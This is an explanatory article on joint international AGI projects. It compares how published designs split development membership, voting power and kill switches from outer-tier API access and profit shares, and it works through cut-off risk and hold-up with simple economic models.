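# Separating development membership from access to outputs in joint AGI projects

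## What a joint AGI project is and which parts of it can be shared separately

A joint AGI project is a programme, sponsored and overseen by several governments, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. The definition follows Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which adds that the AI must do this work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. That is a much higher bar than some people have in mind when they say "AGI".

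No joint AGI project exists. Proposals have circulated since at least 2023, with names such as "CERN for AI" (after the European particle physics laboratory) and "Intelsat for AGI" (after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network), and they disagree about who should belong. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) relies on China taking part from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a joint US-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and explores one between the US government, its allies and Western companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build without either superpower. A single global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, according to *International Agreements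 to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Canada's AI minister was still calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern the technology.

Some of these proposals divide participants into tiers. A core tier of states decides on training and has development rights, meaning the right to take part in training and to hold the weights, methods and know-how it produces. An outer tier takes no part in training and has only output access, the right to use what the project produces. Whether these rights can be cleanly separated depends on how the technology works.

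### From data to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists four resources needed to build an AI system: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. During training, computers repeatedly feed it text, have it predict the next fragment, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. They do this an enormous number of times. Some of the largest known training sets hold more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which the paper compares to about 128 million books. Developers then refine the model for particular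 kinds of task, a stage called post-training. This stage accounts for a growing part of recent improvement, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific assessment of that name.

Development produces the model weights, a set of numbers stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run and alter the model without the developer. However, the files do not contain the methods used to build the model. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading laboratories protect their methods as trade secrets and seldom patent them. A state that obtained only the weights would therefore have one model and no ready way to make its successor.

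Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate activity. Commercial developers commonly keep the weights on servers they control and offer access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends a request, and the server runs the model and returns an answer without sending the weights. The developer can meter the traffic, refuse some requests, slow the service or end it.

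### One large bill and many small ones

The costs divide at the same place. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users and arises wherever they are. Abecassis and colleagues rest their case for pooling on this. In symbols, if *F* is the cost of training, *c* the cost of serving one unit of use, and *Q* the total use across all countries, then

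total cost = *F* + *cQ*, and cost per unit = *F*/*Q* + *c*.

A further country that only sends requests adds *c* times its use to the total cost and leaves *F* unchanged. If it pays more than *c* per unit of use, it helps cover the training bill, which makes an outer tier economically attractive to the core.

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and project that one will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. They project that the cost of the computing cluster behind such a run will rise from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion between 2025 and 2028. Ten states splitting the 2027 run would owe $280 million each, and an eleventh that only used the model would not change that figure. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate past growth, and the training figures leave out salaries. The memo also cites a forecast by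 Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion for a single run by 2026, several times its own estimate for that year. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that using a leading model cost about $18 for a million tokens in and a million out. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, so access can be expensive for the poorest users even if adding them is cheap for the supplier.

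The formula makes the arrangement look better than it is in two ways. *F* is a recurring cost, since keeping up with the frontier takes repeated runs, experiments and failures with every generation of models. Training models and running them for users also require the same kinds of scarce chips, so a busy outer tier could compete with the core's next training run for them.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to need a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, because talented people have to gather somewhere and concentrated compute keeps some advantage over machines linked across borders. Use can be spread more widely, either by sending requests to a guarded server or by copying the weights to servers near the users. Copied weights are much harder to keep secret, and the host country might be able to hold on to them.

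### What an outer tier can receive

The most familiar output is API access, which lets users send requests to a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a CERN for AI that would license its model to selected entities. These entities could offer API access inside their own countries or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning goes beyond sending requests, and designs that include "access" do not always specify which of the two is meant.

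Compute time is an allotted share of hours on a computer that someone else owns and schedules. The outer tier receives an ingredient of AI rather than a model. A state could use its hours to train its own smaller systems in its own languages, which no API permits. Dennis and colleagues point out that compute is of little use to a country without the engineers and data to go with it. The owner can also adjust or withdraw cloud access.

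Safety research access is permission to test or study a model for dangers. The developer sets the level of access. In the Paris call for AI safety and security, backed by six governments and ten AI companies, the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, commit to permitting some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it is still unclear how the commitments would bind. An outer-tier state with this kind of access learns what dangers it is exposed to but does not receive a service.

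A benefit share is a claim on the project's income, or on goods made with its models, with or without a vote. The best-known mechanism for private firms is the Windfall Clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes it as a company binding itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Money is the most flexible of the four outputs because a government can spend it on chips, subscriptions or something unrelated to AI, though it can't buy a model whose owner declines to sell.

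### The case for a small core, and the objection to it

Much of the argument for limiting how many parties develop AGI concerns secrecy. Stolen weights work as well as the originals, and Forethought counts the larger number of actors in an international project as a security disadvantage compared with a purely American one. Dennis and colleagues add that nobody can practically recall a capability once it has spread through some forms of access. In an early survey of possible institutions, Google DeepMind (2023) described the same difficulty as a tension between sharing AI's benefits and preventing proliferation.

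A small group also reaches agreement sooner, and a project that has to wait for thirty governments may fall behind competitors that can decide alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes this a design principle. It argues that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving countries other than the United States real influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. A single project with no close rival could also take the time to stop and check its work. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time might be hugely valuable.

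These arrangements serve the core members, while the outer tier receives benefits in return for staying out of the race. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering membership of a collaborative, and access to its safe technology, to countries that accept common rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sees shared AI resources as a way to bring in states that are not at the forefront. Dennis and colleagues explain that a state that is behind can invest in a risky race it will probably lose, or cut that spending and take a share of what the leader produces. Staying out is the better choice if the promised share is good enough and the state believes it will receive it. They also report that, in formal models of AI competition, sharing the technology itself may narrow the gap and tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have skipped.

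The standing objection to tiered projects is that users depend on makers, which gives them reason to doubt promises of access. Abecassis and colleagues list what a maker can do to a dependent state: copy sensitive data that passes through the model, degrade or end the service, hold back the best capabilities, build in its own values, or worsen the terms of trade. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than if it had never been promised any. The risk became real in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models for a time. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, treat the episode as a reminder of how much of the world relies on Washington's consent.

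Outer-tier membership may still be worthwhile despite this strong objection, because declining also has drawbacks. A state that avoids foreign AI to stay independent may fall steadily behind those that adopt it, a risk Abecassis and colleagues call weakness. Most candidates for the outer tier would also not be giving up a frontier programme they would otherwise have had. No middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

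How much a state loses in a cut-off (the withdrawal of access by the supplier or the supplier's government) depends largely on its fallback, meaning what it can still use or build afterwards. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. In a late 2025 memo, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of such models behind closed ones at about three months in certain capabilities, and elsewhere in the memo at more than six months. If the gap stays near that size, a cut-off would set a country back by some months. If governments stop the release of powerful open models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect them to attempt on security grounds, the loss could be far greater.

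### Six questions about control

"Access" is too broad a term for comparing these arrangements, so the table divides its important aspects into six questions that can be asked about each tier of any design. The last column gives the answers for a state that has only API access.

| Question | What a "yes" takes | With API access alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can it use the model? | A connection and permission to send requests | Yes, while the supplier agrees |
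| Can it inspect it? | Enough access to look for dangers and hidden behaviour; at the fullest, the weights and training records | Only from outside, by studying the answers |
| Can it alter it? | The weights, or a fine-tuning service | No, or within limits the developer sets |
| Can it keep it if relations break down? | A copy of the weights, and chips to run them, beyond the supplier's reach | No |
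| Can it stop it? | A switch or a legal power that halts training or use | Only its own use |
| Can it vote on it? | A seat where members take decisions, with enough votes to affect them | No |

Control over a joint AGI project and access to its models can be shared separately. A state could hold voting shares in a project whose models it is not allowed to run. It could also have the power to shut down a data centre but not to read the model weights stored there. A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can use, inspect, modify and keep it, but has no say over the next model, and the one it keeps loses value as more capable models are developed.

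Keeping the model is the hardest of the six to settle by treaty. No agreement foresees every dispute, and someone has to decide the cases it leaves open. Economists call the power to decide those cases residual control, and here it includes deciding whether to keep supplying access at all. With an API, that power belongs to whoever operates the server, and ultimately to whichever government can give the operator orders. A written guarantee of access may make it politically harder to cut off access, but it does not change who controls the server.

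### Evidence without a working example

Nobody has run a joint AGI project, so everything known about how an outer tier would respond to one comes from related cases. Published designs set out what each tier would receive, but none has been tested in a dispute. Economic models trace how access, profit shares and control change a state's incentives, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about what states want. Technical work is more reliable but narrower. It can establish what a user can learn or change at a given level of access, and experiments on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) test how much of a model a customer can copy through the API. This work does not establish whether a government would be satisfied with that access.

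Shared supercomputers and government safety testing have operating records, but at much lower stakes than AGI. The June 2026 cut-off withdrew frontier access from foreign customers of private companies, whereas members of a joint project might have had votes or contracts to invoke. Governments have since said what they want, but that may differ from what they would pay for.

Institutions that separated makers from users in particle physics, vaccines, satellites and nuclear fuel have existed long enough to show whether the users stayed content or built their own, which the evidence from AI cannot yet show. The analogy with AI is their weak point. CERN's members pooled money because accelerators had become very expensive, and frontier AI is very expensive too, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stresses that AI is far more dual-use, with civilian and military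 value in the same system. This makes it harder to give outsiders access than it is at a physics laboratory, where nobody expects visitors' results to decide a war.

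## What published designs give the core and the outer tiers

Most proposals for a joint AGI project are too general to answer the six questions about control. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is an exception because its appendix contains a draft treaty with shares, votes and penalties. Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but readers can use them to calculate what an outer-tier state would hold. Three other designs make good comparisons because each offers outsiders something different: a copy of the model, the results of research, or shares in a company.

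### Members, non-members and "good standing"

"Intelsat for AGI" has nine founding members. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. It admits the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides the US a say.

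The chip-supplying founders could also threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from an American project that excluded them, which most other countries could not do.

Other governments, and large companies, can become non-founding members by buying equity and accepting the project's rules. Everyone else is a non-member, and is "in good standing" if it has not attacked a member and has verifiably not trained a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without the project's permission. That limit is about 50 times the computation that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. So an outer-tier state could still build its own AI, up to a limit that the project can change.

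In exchange, non-members in good standing receive:

- cheap but restricted API access to the models the project chooses to offer
- the ability to trade in AI products
- a small share of the equity
- promises that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and will give them a fair share of newly valuable resources

Countries not in good standing receive none of this, and the project cuts them out of all AI-related trade.

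Only members are listed as able to buy frontier chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. A non-member that kept every rule would therefore struggle to find the hardware even for the training the treaty allows it, and would have little to fall back on if it were cut off.

### How the votes add up

The proposal divides equity as follows, and votes follow equity.

| Holder | Equity | Does it vote? |
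|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Non-founding members, who buy it in stages | 23% | Countries do; companies and individuals do not |

With 52% of the vote, the US can take ordinary decisions alone and block any that others propose. Forethought says it chose this share for feasibility, since the likely alternative is an AGI that the US controls entirely. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, so its government might consider a bare majority modest.

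Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values it learns, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether a non-member is in good standing, how to enforce the project's agreements, and whether to amend the treaty. The main text of the proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

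How much this omission matters depends on which equity counts. If every share votes, the US needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. But shares held by companies carry no vote. If *n* percentage points of equity have no vote and drop out of the count, then

US share of votes = 52 / (100 − *n*),

which reaches two-thirds at *n* = 22. If companies bought the whole 23%, the US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty it could then declare another country out of good standing, or rewrite the treaty itself, without a single vote from anyone else. The same would be true at the very start, before the project had sold any of the 23%, if unsold equity also stayed out of the count.

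The 10% set aside for countries in good standing complicates this further. Forethought ties votes to equity and denies them only to shareholders that are not countries, which suggests that this 10% votes. However, the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as something members get in addition to what non-members get, which suggests that it doesn't. The possible results are far apart:

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | US share of votes | US alone reaches two-thirds? |
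|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52/100 = 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The wording could also be read more strictly, as requiring two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, for a major decision. In the last row of the table, only 67 points could vote and a decision would need 66.7 of them. Any founder with more than a third of a point would then have a veto, whereas the looser reading would give the United States control.

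The six-of-nine condition would settle this for the founders, because the US would always need five other founders, but it would not help the outer tier. The nine founders hold 67% of the equity, just above two-thirds, so on all of these readings they can pass any major decision they agree on. Other countries' votes could matter only when the founders disagree. For example, if every share votes, the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, and two of them dissent, the remaining seven founders would have about 63% and would need another 3.4 points from countries outside the founding group.

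Some of the decisions that matter most to an outer-tier state might never come to such a vote. The treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, but not setting the price of API access or the restrictions on it. These would apparently be ordinary decisions, which the US can make alone.

### What one outer-tier state would hold

Half of the 10% goes to countries in equal parts and half in proportion to population. With *N* eligible countries that have *P* people between them, a country of *p* people receives

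5% / *N* + 5% × *p* / *P*.

Suppose that 150 countries with 6 billion people are eligible. A state of 50 million would receive 0.033% for being a country and 0.042% for its population, or about 0.075%. If the project paid out $100 billion in profit, this state would get $75 million, or $1.50 per person. A state of one million would get about $34 per person, because the per-country share is the same regardless of population. These are small sums for a government giving up frontier AI, though they would grow if AGI earned as much as its developers hope. At $10 trillion in annual profit, the larger state would receive $150 per person each year.

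Board seats are for countries with more than 1% of the investment, so the same stake would not qualify our example state for one. The state has less than 0.1% of the equity, and it received that equity free, so it may have no investment to count. Even if free equity counted, a country would need about 1.16 billion people to reach 1%, and only India and China have that many.

A state could instead gain entry by investing. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of one such run is $10 billion. Smaller states might invest together, since "economic areas" such as the EU can become members. However, the proposal describes the board as one for countries.

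In the original Intelsat, members that used the satellites more had more votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. In the AGI version, a country would not gain votes by sending more requests.

The treaty is also temporary, and its parties must agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If the project succeeds, outer-tier states will renegotiate when the core already has AGI and they have gone years without developing their own. This seems to me one of the design's weakest points for them, because they would have much less to bargain with than when they signed.

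### Split weights and kill switches

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, and Forethought worries that the US might take over the data centres once it had AGI, which would let it ignore the other members' votes. The proposal includes two physical safeguards against such a takeover.

One is to encrypt the model weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that any six of the nine can open them together. A technique called Shamir's secret sharing can do this. The project locks the weights with a secret number *s*, chooses a random curve

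*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>,

and gives each founder one point on it. Six points determine the curve, and so reveal *s*, which is its value at zero. With the arithmetic done over a suitable finite set of numbers, five points reveal nothing about *s*. Four founders could thus keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate.

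This works best for a model in storage. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to answer requests, and whoever controls it may be able to copy them. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

The other safeguard gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought concedes that the US might refuse this. A milder version would give each founder a fixed fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy only its own.

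Both safeguards protect the smaller founders from the US. A non-member has no part of the key and no switch, and could only appeal to the founders if the project ended its API access. Even members would know less than Intelsat's members did. One reply in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* notes that Intelsat shared all its technical information, whereas an AGI project could share only some.

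### A licensed copy in each country

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways a US-led allied partnership could distribute a finished model. Users in participating countries could access it through a central API, which would lower the risk of theft. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model and serve local users with shorter delays.

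The paper compares the licensed copy to nuclear fuel. A central plant enriches uranium to a low level and ships it to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it. An international AI agency would similarly monitor the licensed entities to stop them from passing the weights on or fine-tuning the model to do dangerous things.

The analogy is limited because a model, unlike reactor fuel, is not used up. If relations broke down, a country with a licensed copy would still have the files and the chips to run them, unless the project had built in some way to disable them. A licensed copy is therefore a much better fallback than an API account, but for the same reason a supplier might prefer never to send the weights.

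Possession does not give a state a vote in this design. According to the paper, unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions each risk either gridlock or the US being outvoted. The paper predicts that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its allies, who could object or leave. The allies would help pay for training, but the clusters would be in the US, under American security.

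The allies could seriously threaten to leave, because they control much of the chip supply chain, have skilled people and cheap energy, and could in principle build a rival project. The paper calls a rival project very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the US for their defence.

Participating countries might also receive hardware late. The project could have first, perhaps exclusive, claim on each new generation of chips, and sell or transfer them to the licensed entities once it moved on to the next. In the paper, decisions on new stages are expected every one to two years, which gives a rough idea of the lag.

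The paper proposes few definite terms for countries outside the alliance and mostly raises questions. It mentions a moral case for sharing with the Global South, because everyone bears some of the risk. It also mentions a possible deal in which poorer countries offer something in return, such as preventing AI misuse on their territory, but leaves the question of their bargaining power to further research.

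### MAGIC and the sharing of results

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* separates development from benefits more sharply. One secure facility would do all advanced AI research, and its member states would ban everyone else from training above a compute threshold. The threshold suggested in 2023 was 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's and about a twentieth of the compute needed for GPT-4. In the proposal, the threshold is expected to fall as training methods improve, so signatories would have less and less room to develop their own models. Countries that did not sign would face export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

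The paper calls for many states to join the ban but only a few to take part in the research. It argues that states would still have strong reasons to join without access to the internal research, because they would gain economically and be safer.

Their first benefits would be scientific results, such as medical breakthroughs from narrow AI systems. MAGIC would release these results after checking that they were safe. Giving a result to one more country costs little or nothing. Member states might later deploy general-purpose systems and share the profits, but only if those systems proved controllable. Some versions add a "compute bank" that researchers could use remotely while its operators monitored their use.

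Results have an advantage over API access because a country can keep them. Once its hospitals know how to make a drug, nobody can take that knowledge away. The country would still depend on MAGIC for the next discovery, and it could not direct the research towards its own diseases or crops unless it had influence over the project.

How much influence an outer-tier state would have is uncertain. The MAGIC proposal promises a meaningful say in the direction of AI, and an equitable mechanism for sharing benefits, to states that would otherwise be sidelined, but it contains no voting rule and no formula for the shares. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, describes it as democratic oversight in which world leaders and AI experts determine when innovation is safe. An outer-tier state would need to know which leaders would decide, and what would happen when they disagreed, before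 it signed.

### Open Global Investment

A foreign state could also own part of the developer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, probably in the US, and that people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution invented for AGI, and that wealthy and powerful shareholders would resist an attempt to seize the company. This plan is the easiest of the four to start because it resembles the present situation and doesn't first need a treaty.

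In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone might buy Class A shares. Classes B and C could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to key parties such as founders.

If, for illustration, 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, every 100 shares would carry 90 + 90 + 1,000 = 1,180 votes. Bostrom suggests that a single country might own up to, say, 20% of the company. A state that held all of its 20% in Class A would collect a fifth of the distributed profits but cast only 1.7% of the votes.

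Owning shares does not include a right to use the product. The company decides whom to sell to, and the host government can block sales, which Bostrom thinks it may well do for military reasons. Under an order like the American one of June 2026, a foreign shareholder would keep its shares but lose access to the product. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects, and claims only that a share of the profits could make those projects less urgent.

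Foreign governments could also influence the company by regulating its products at home, using diplomacy, invoking any international agreements, suing in American courts if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public, or seizing data centres on their own territory. Bostrom also describes a shared kill switch, in which *M* countries hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while at least *N* of them keep sending signed messages. Stopping the data centres takes *M* − *N* + 1 countries, so with nine keyholders and *N* = 4, any six could do it.

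In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a defender of the model calls it a "dual veto", because both the company and the host government must favour a step before it happens. This may restrain the US government, but neither veto belongs to a foreign state. Critics object that the plan would enrich founders and early investors whose work they consider dangerous. Another concern raised there is tunnelling, in which insiders divert a company's value to themselves. The defender fairly answers that officials misuse their positions in other kinds of organisation too. Still, a foreign minority shareholder would rely largely on the host country's courts for a remedy.

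Money would also limit who takes part. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Forethought's 10% at least goes to countries that can't afford to invest. Bostrom also notes that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which gives foreign governments another reason to prefer an Intelsat-like project.

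### The designs compared

The table applies the six questions to the main tiers of each design. It records what the designs provide for, which is evidence of their authors' intentions and not of how governments would behave. For example, South Korea might have access to a kill switch but never dare to use it against the US, which defends it. The US might have the votes to cut off a partner but decide that doing so was not worth the dispute.

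| Tier | Use it? | Inspect it? | Alter it? | Keep it? | Stop it? | Vote on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI: United States | Yes | Through the project | Through the project | Part of the key, and half the computing power | Kill switch | 52% of equity; ordinary decisions alone |
| Intelsat for AGI: other founders | Yes | Through the project | Through the project | Part of the key | Kill switch | 15% together; four can block major decisions under the main text |
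| Intelsat for AGI: non-founding member states | Yes | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | No | In proportion to equity |
| Intelsat for AGI: non-members in good standing | Restricted API | From outside | No provision | No | No | Unclear, and very little at most |
| Allied partnership: ally with central API | Yes | From outside | No provision | No | Only by withdrawing support | Consulted |
| Allied partnership: ally with licensed copy | Yes | Yes, under monitoring | Fine-tuning, within limits | Has a copy, under licence | Its own copy | Consulted |
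| MAGIC: signatory outside the research | Results first, perhaps models later | No | No | Results, but not the model | No | No voting rule |
| Open Global Investment: foreign state with shares | As a customer, if company and host agree | No right from shares | No right from shares | Shares, but not the model | Only with an optional shared switch | Depends on class of share |

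## Economic theory on access, profit shares and control

The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" does not specify the price of API access or the restrictions on it. The economic theory of incomplete contracts explains who gains when the parties must fill such gaps later.

### Hold-up

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership of an asset as holding the residual rights to it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract doesn't cover, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

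This power matters most once the other side has come to depend on the asset. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to be important. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine can supply it without breaking the contract. Because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal, the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

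An outer-tier state with API access resembles the power plant. A treaty might guarantee it "access to the project's models", but when the core trains a new model, someone must still decide whether the guarantee covers it, how quickly the servers will respond, and which requests they will refuse. The state could leave easily in the first year, but its bargaining position weakens with every hospital and ministry that it reorganises around the models.

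Hold-up can do harm even without a dispute. The power plant's owners can foresee the danger, so they may build equally far from several mines and pay more for transport. An outer-tier state might likewise avoid using AI wherever losing access would hurt, and so benefit less from its membership.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a numerical example. They define ownership as only the right to exclude others from an asset, which describes well what an API operator has. The example involves a yacht, its skipper, a chef and a rich customer. The chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100 to himself, which would make his cooking worth 240 to the customer. They bargain over the 240 only after the chef has paid for his training. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone, expects half (120), and learns the cuisine.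 If the skipper owns it, the skipper must also agree, so the chef expects a third (80) and doesn't learn it. A net gain of 140 is then lost, although nobody has cheated.

The same arithmetic applies to a state that must spend 100 on retraining its civil service to gain 240 from a model. If one party controls access, the state can expect to keep 120 and should go ahead. If the developer and its home government can each refuse access, as in Bostrom's Open Global Investment, the state should not go ahead, because it can expect to keep only 80, less than the retraining costs.

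The core can also use the theory to argue for keeping control. Hart points out that mine managers have less reason to look for new ideas if they need the plant owner's permission to try them and may lose part of the gain. Developers might similarly put less effort into better models if outer-tier states could veto their release. Hart and Moore also find that assets that are useless apart should have a single owner, since separate owners can hold each other up. Dividing the key to the model weights among nine founders deliberately departs from this rule, allowing some obstruction in order to stop one state from acting alone.

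Hart acknowledges that a clever contract could, in principle, make ownership unnecessary, which is a problem for the theory's foundations. For example, the mine would state its costs, the plant could challenge the statement, and a third party would collect large fines for lies and false accusations. Hart knows of nobody who has used such a scheme, and concludes that people are not fully rational. A simpler obstacle between states is that no court can reliably collect a fine from a great power.

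### When the supplier wants something other than money

In the coal example, the two sides can renegotiate and the coal keeps coming, because the mine's owner wants money. A government that controls a supplier might instead want a change of foreign policy, or might want the customer to go without. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how economic networks make this kind of coercion possible. In many of these networks, a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, and some states can use the hubs to collect valuable information or shut adversaries out, as the United States has done in counterterrorism and nonproliferation. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can do this only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hubs.

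A frontier model behind an API could become such a hub. Requests from many countries would pass through a few data centres, and the government with authority over them might read the traffic or order the operator to cut off service. A state could then lose access over a dispute unrelated to AI, and paying the operator would not restore it.

### An outsider's choice in numbers

Suppose that a state has to choose between API access and an AI programme of its own. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Access is worth 100 a year while it lasts, after the state has paid for it. In a year with a cut-off, the state gets no benefit and suffers 150 in disruption. Its own programme would net 20 a year. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, the average yearly value of access is

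100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 100 − 250*p*.

This is more than 20 as long as *p* is below 32%. A state that cared only about averages would therefore accept a quite unreliable supplier. At 32% a year, the chance of at least one cut-off in ten years is about 98%.

More generally, if access is worth *V*, a cut-off costs *L* and the state's own programme nets *N*, access is the better choice while

*p* < (*V* − *N*) / (*V* + *L*).

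| What changes | Highest acceptable yearly chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| A good fallback reduces the cost of a cut-off to 50 | 53% |
| Heavier dependence raises the cost of a cut-off to 300 | 20% |
| The state's own programme would net 60 | 16% |
| The state's own programme would lose 50 | 60% |
| Access is worth 200, but a cut-off costs 500 | 26% |

A state that would lose money on its own programme, as most candidates for the outer tier would, should accept a lot of risk. In the last row, access is twice as valuable as before, but the state should tolerate less risk because its dependence has grown faster than its benefits.

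These thresholds assume that a cut-off lasts one year. Suppose instead that it is permanent, and that the state has let its engineers go and gets nothing afterwards. If the state values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, its own programme is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200 in total. Access has a total value *W*, where

*W* = (1 − *p*)(100 + 0.9*W*) − 150*p*.

Setting *W* equal to 200 gives *p* = 80/430, so the threshold falls from 32% to about 19%. It would stay at 32% if the state could start its own programme, on the same terms, in the year after the cut-off. This gives outer-tier states a reason to keep some engineers and computing power even if they never expect to compete at the frontier.

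The calculation also assumes that cut-offs happen at a fixed rate, whatever anyone does. But the supplier decides whether to cut off access, and may be able to extract payment just by threatening to. A dependent state is 250 better off with access than without it (100 instead of −150). If the supplier would lose nothing from a cut-off and the two sides split the 250 equally, the state pays an extra 125 and ends up with −25. It would have done better with its own programme, even though its access was never interrupted.

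### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

A follower that could still build advanced AI can itself threaten to race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares technology and the follower stays out of the race.

The model has two states, one of which starts ahead. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, and neither state knows how many discoveries it will take. In every later round, the winner gains something and the loser takes a loss. Ordinary discoveries also bring benefits before the race ends. The two states split the benefit of discoveries they both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of those it alone knows.

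Under the deal, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, they stop cooperating permanently. The follower saves the cost of research and receives technology that the leader has already tested. The leader is certain to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

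Whether both accept depends largely on the gap between leader and follower. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, there is no race once the follower is far enough behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are larger, the follower may want to do research however far behind it is, and the leader may share only with a follower close enough to be dangerous. In one worked example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, so both cooperate only when the gap is exactly two. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, there is a race whatever the gap.

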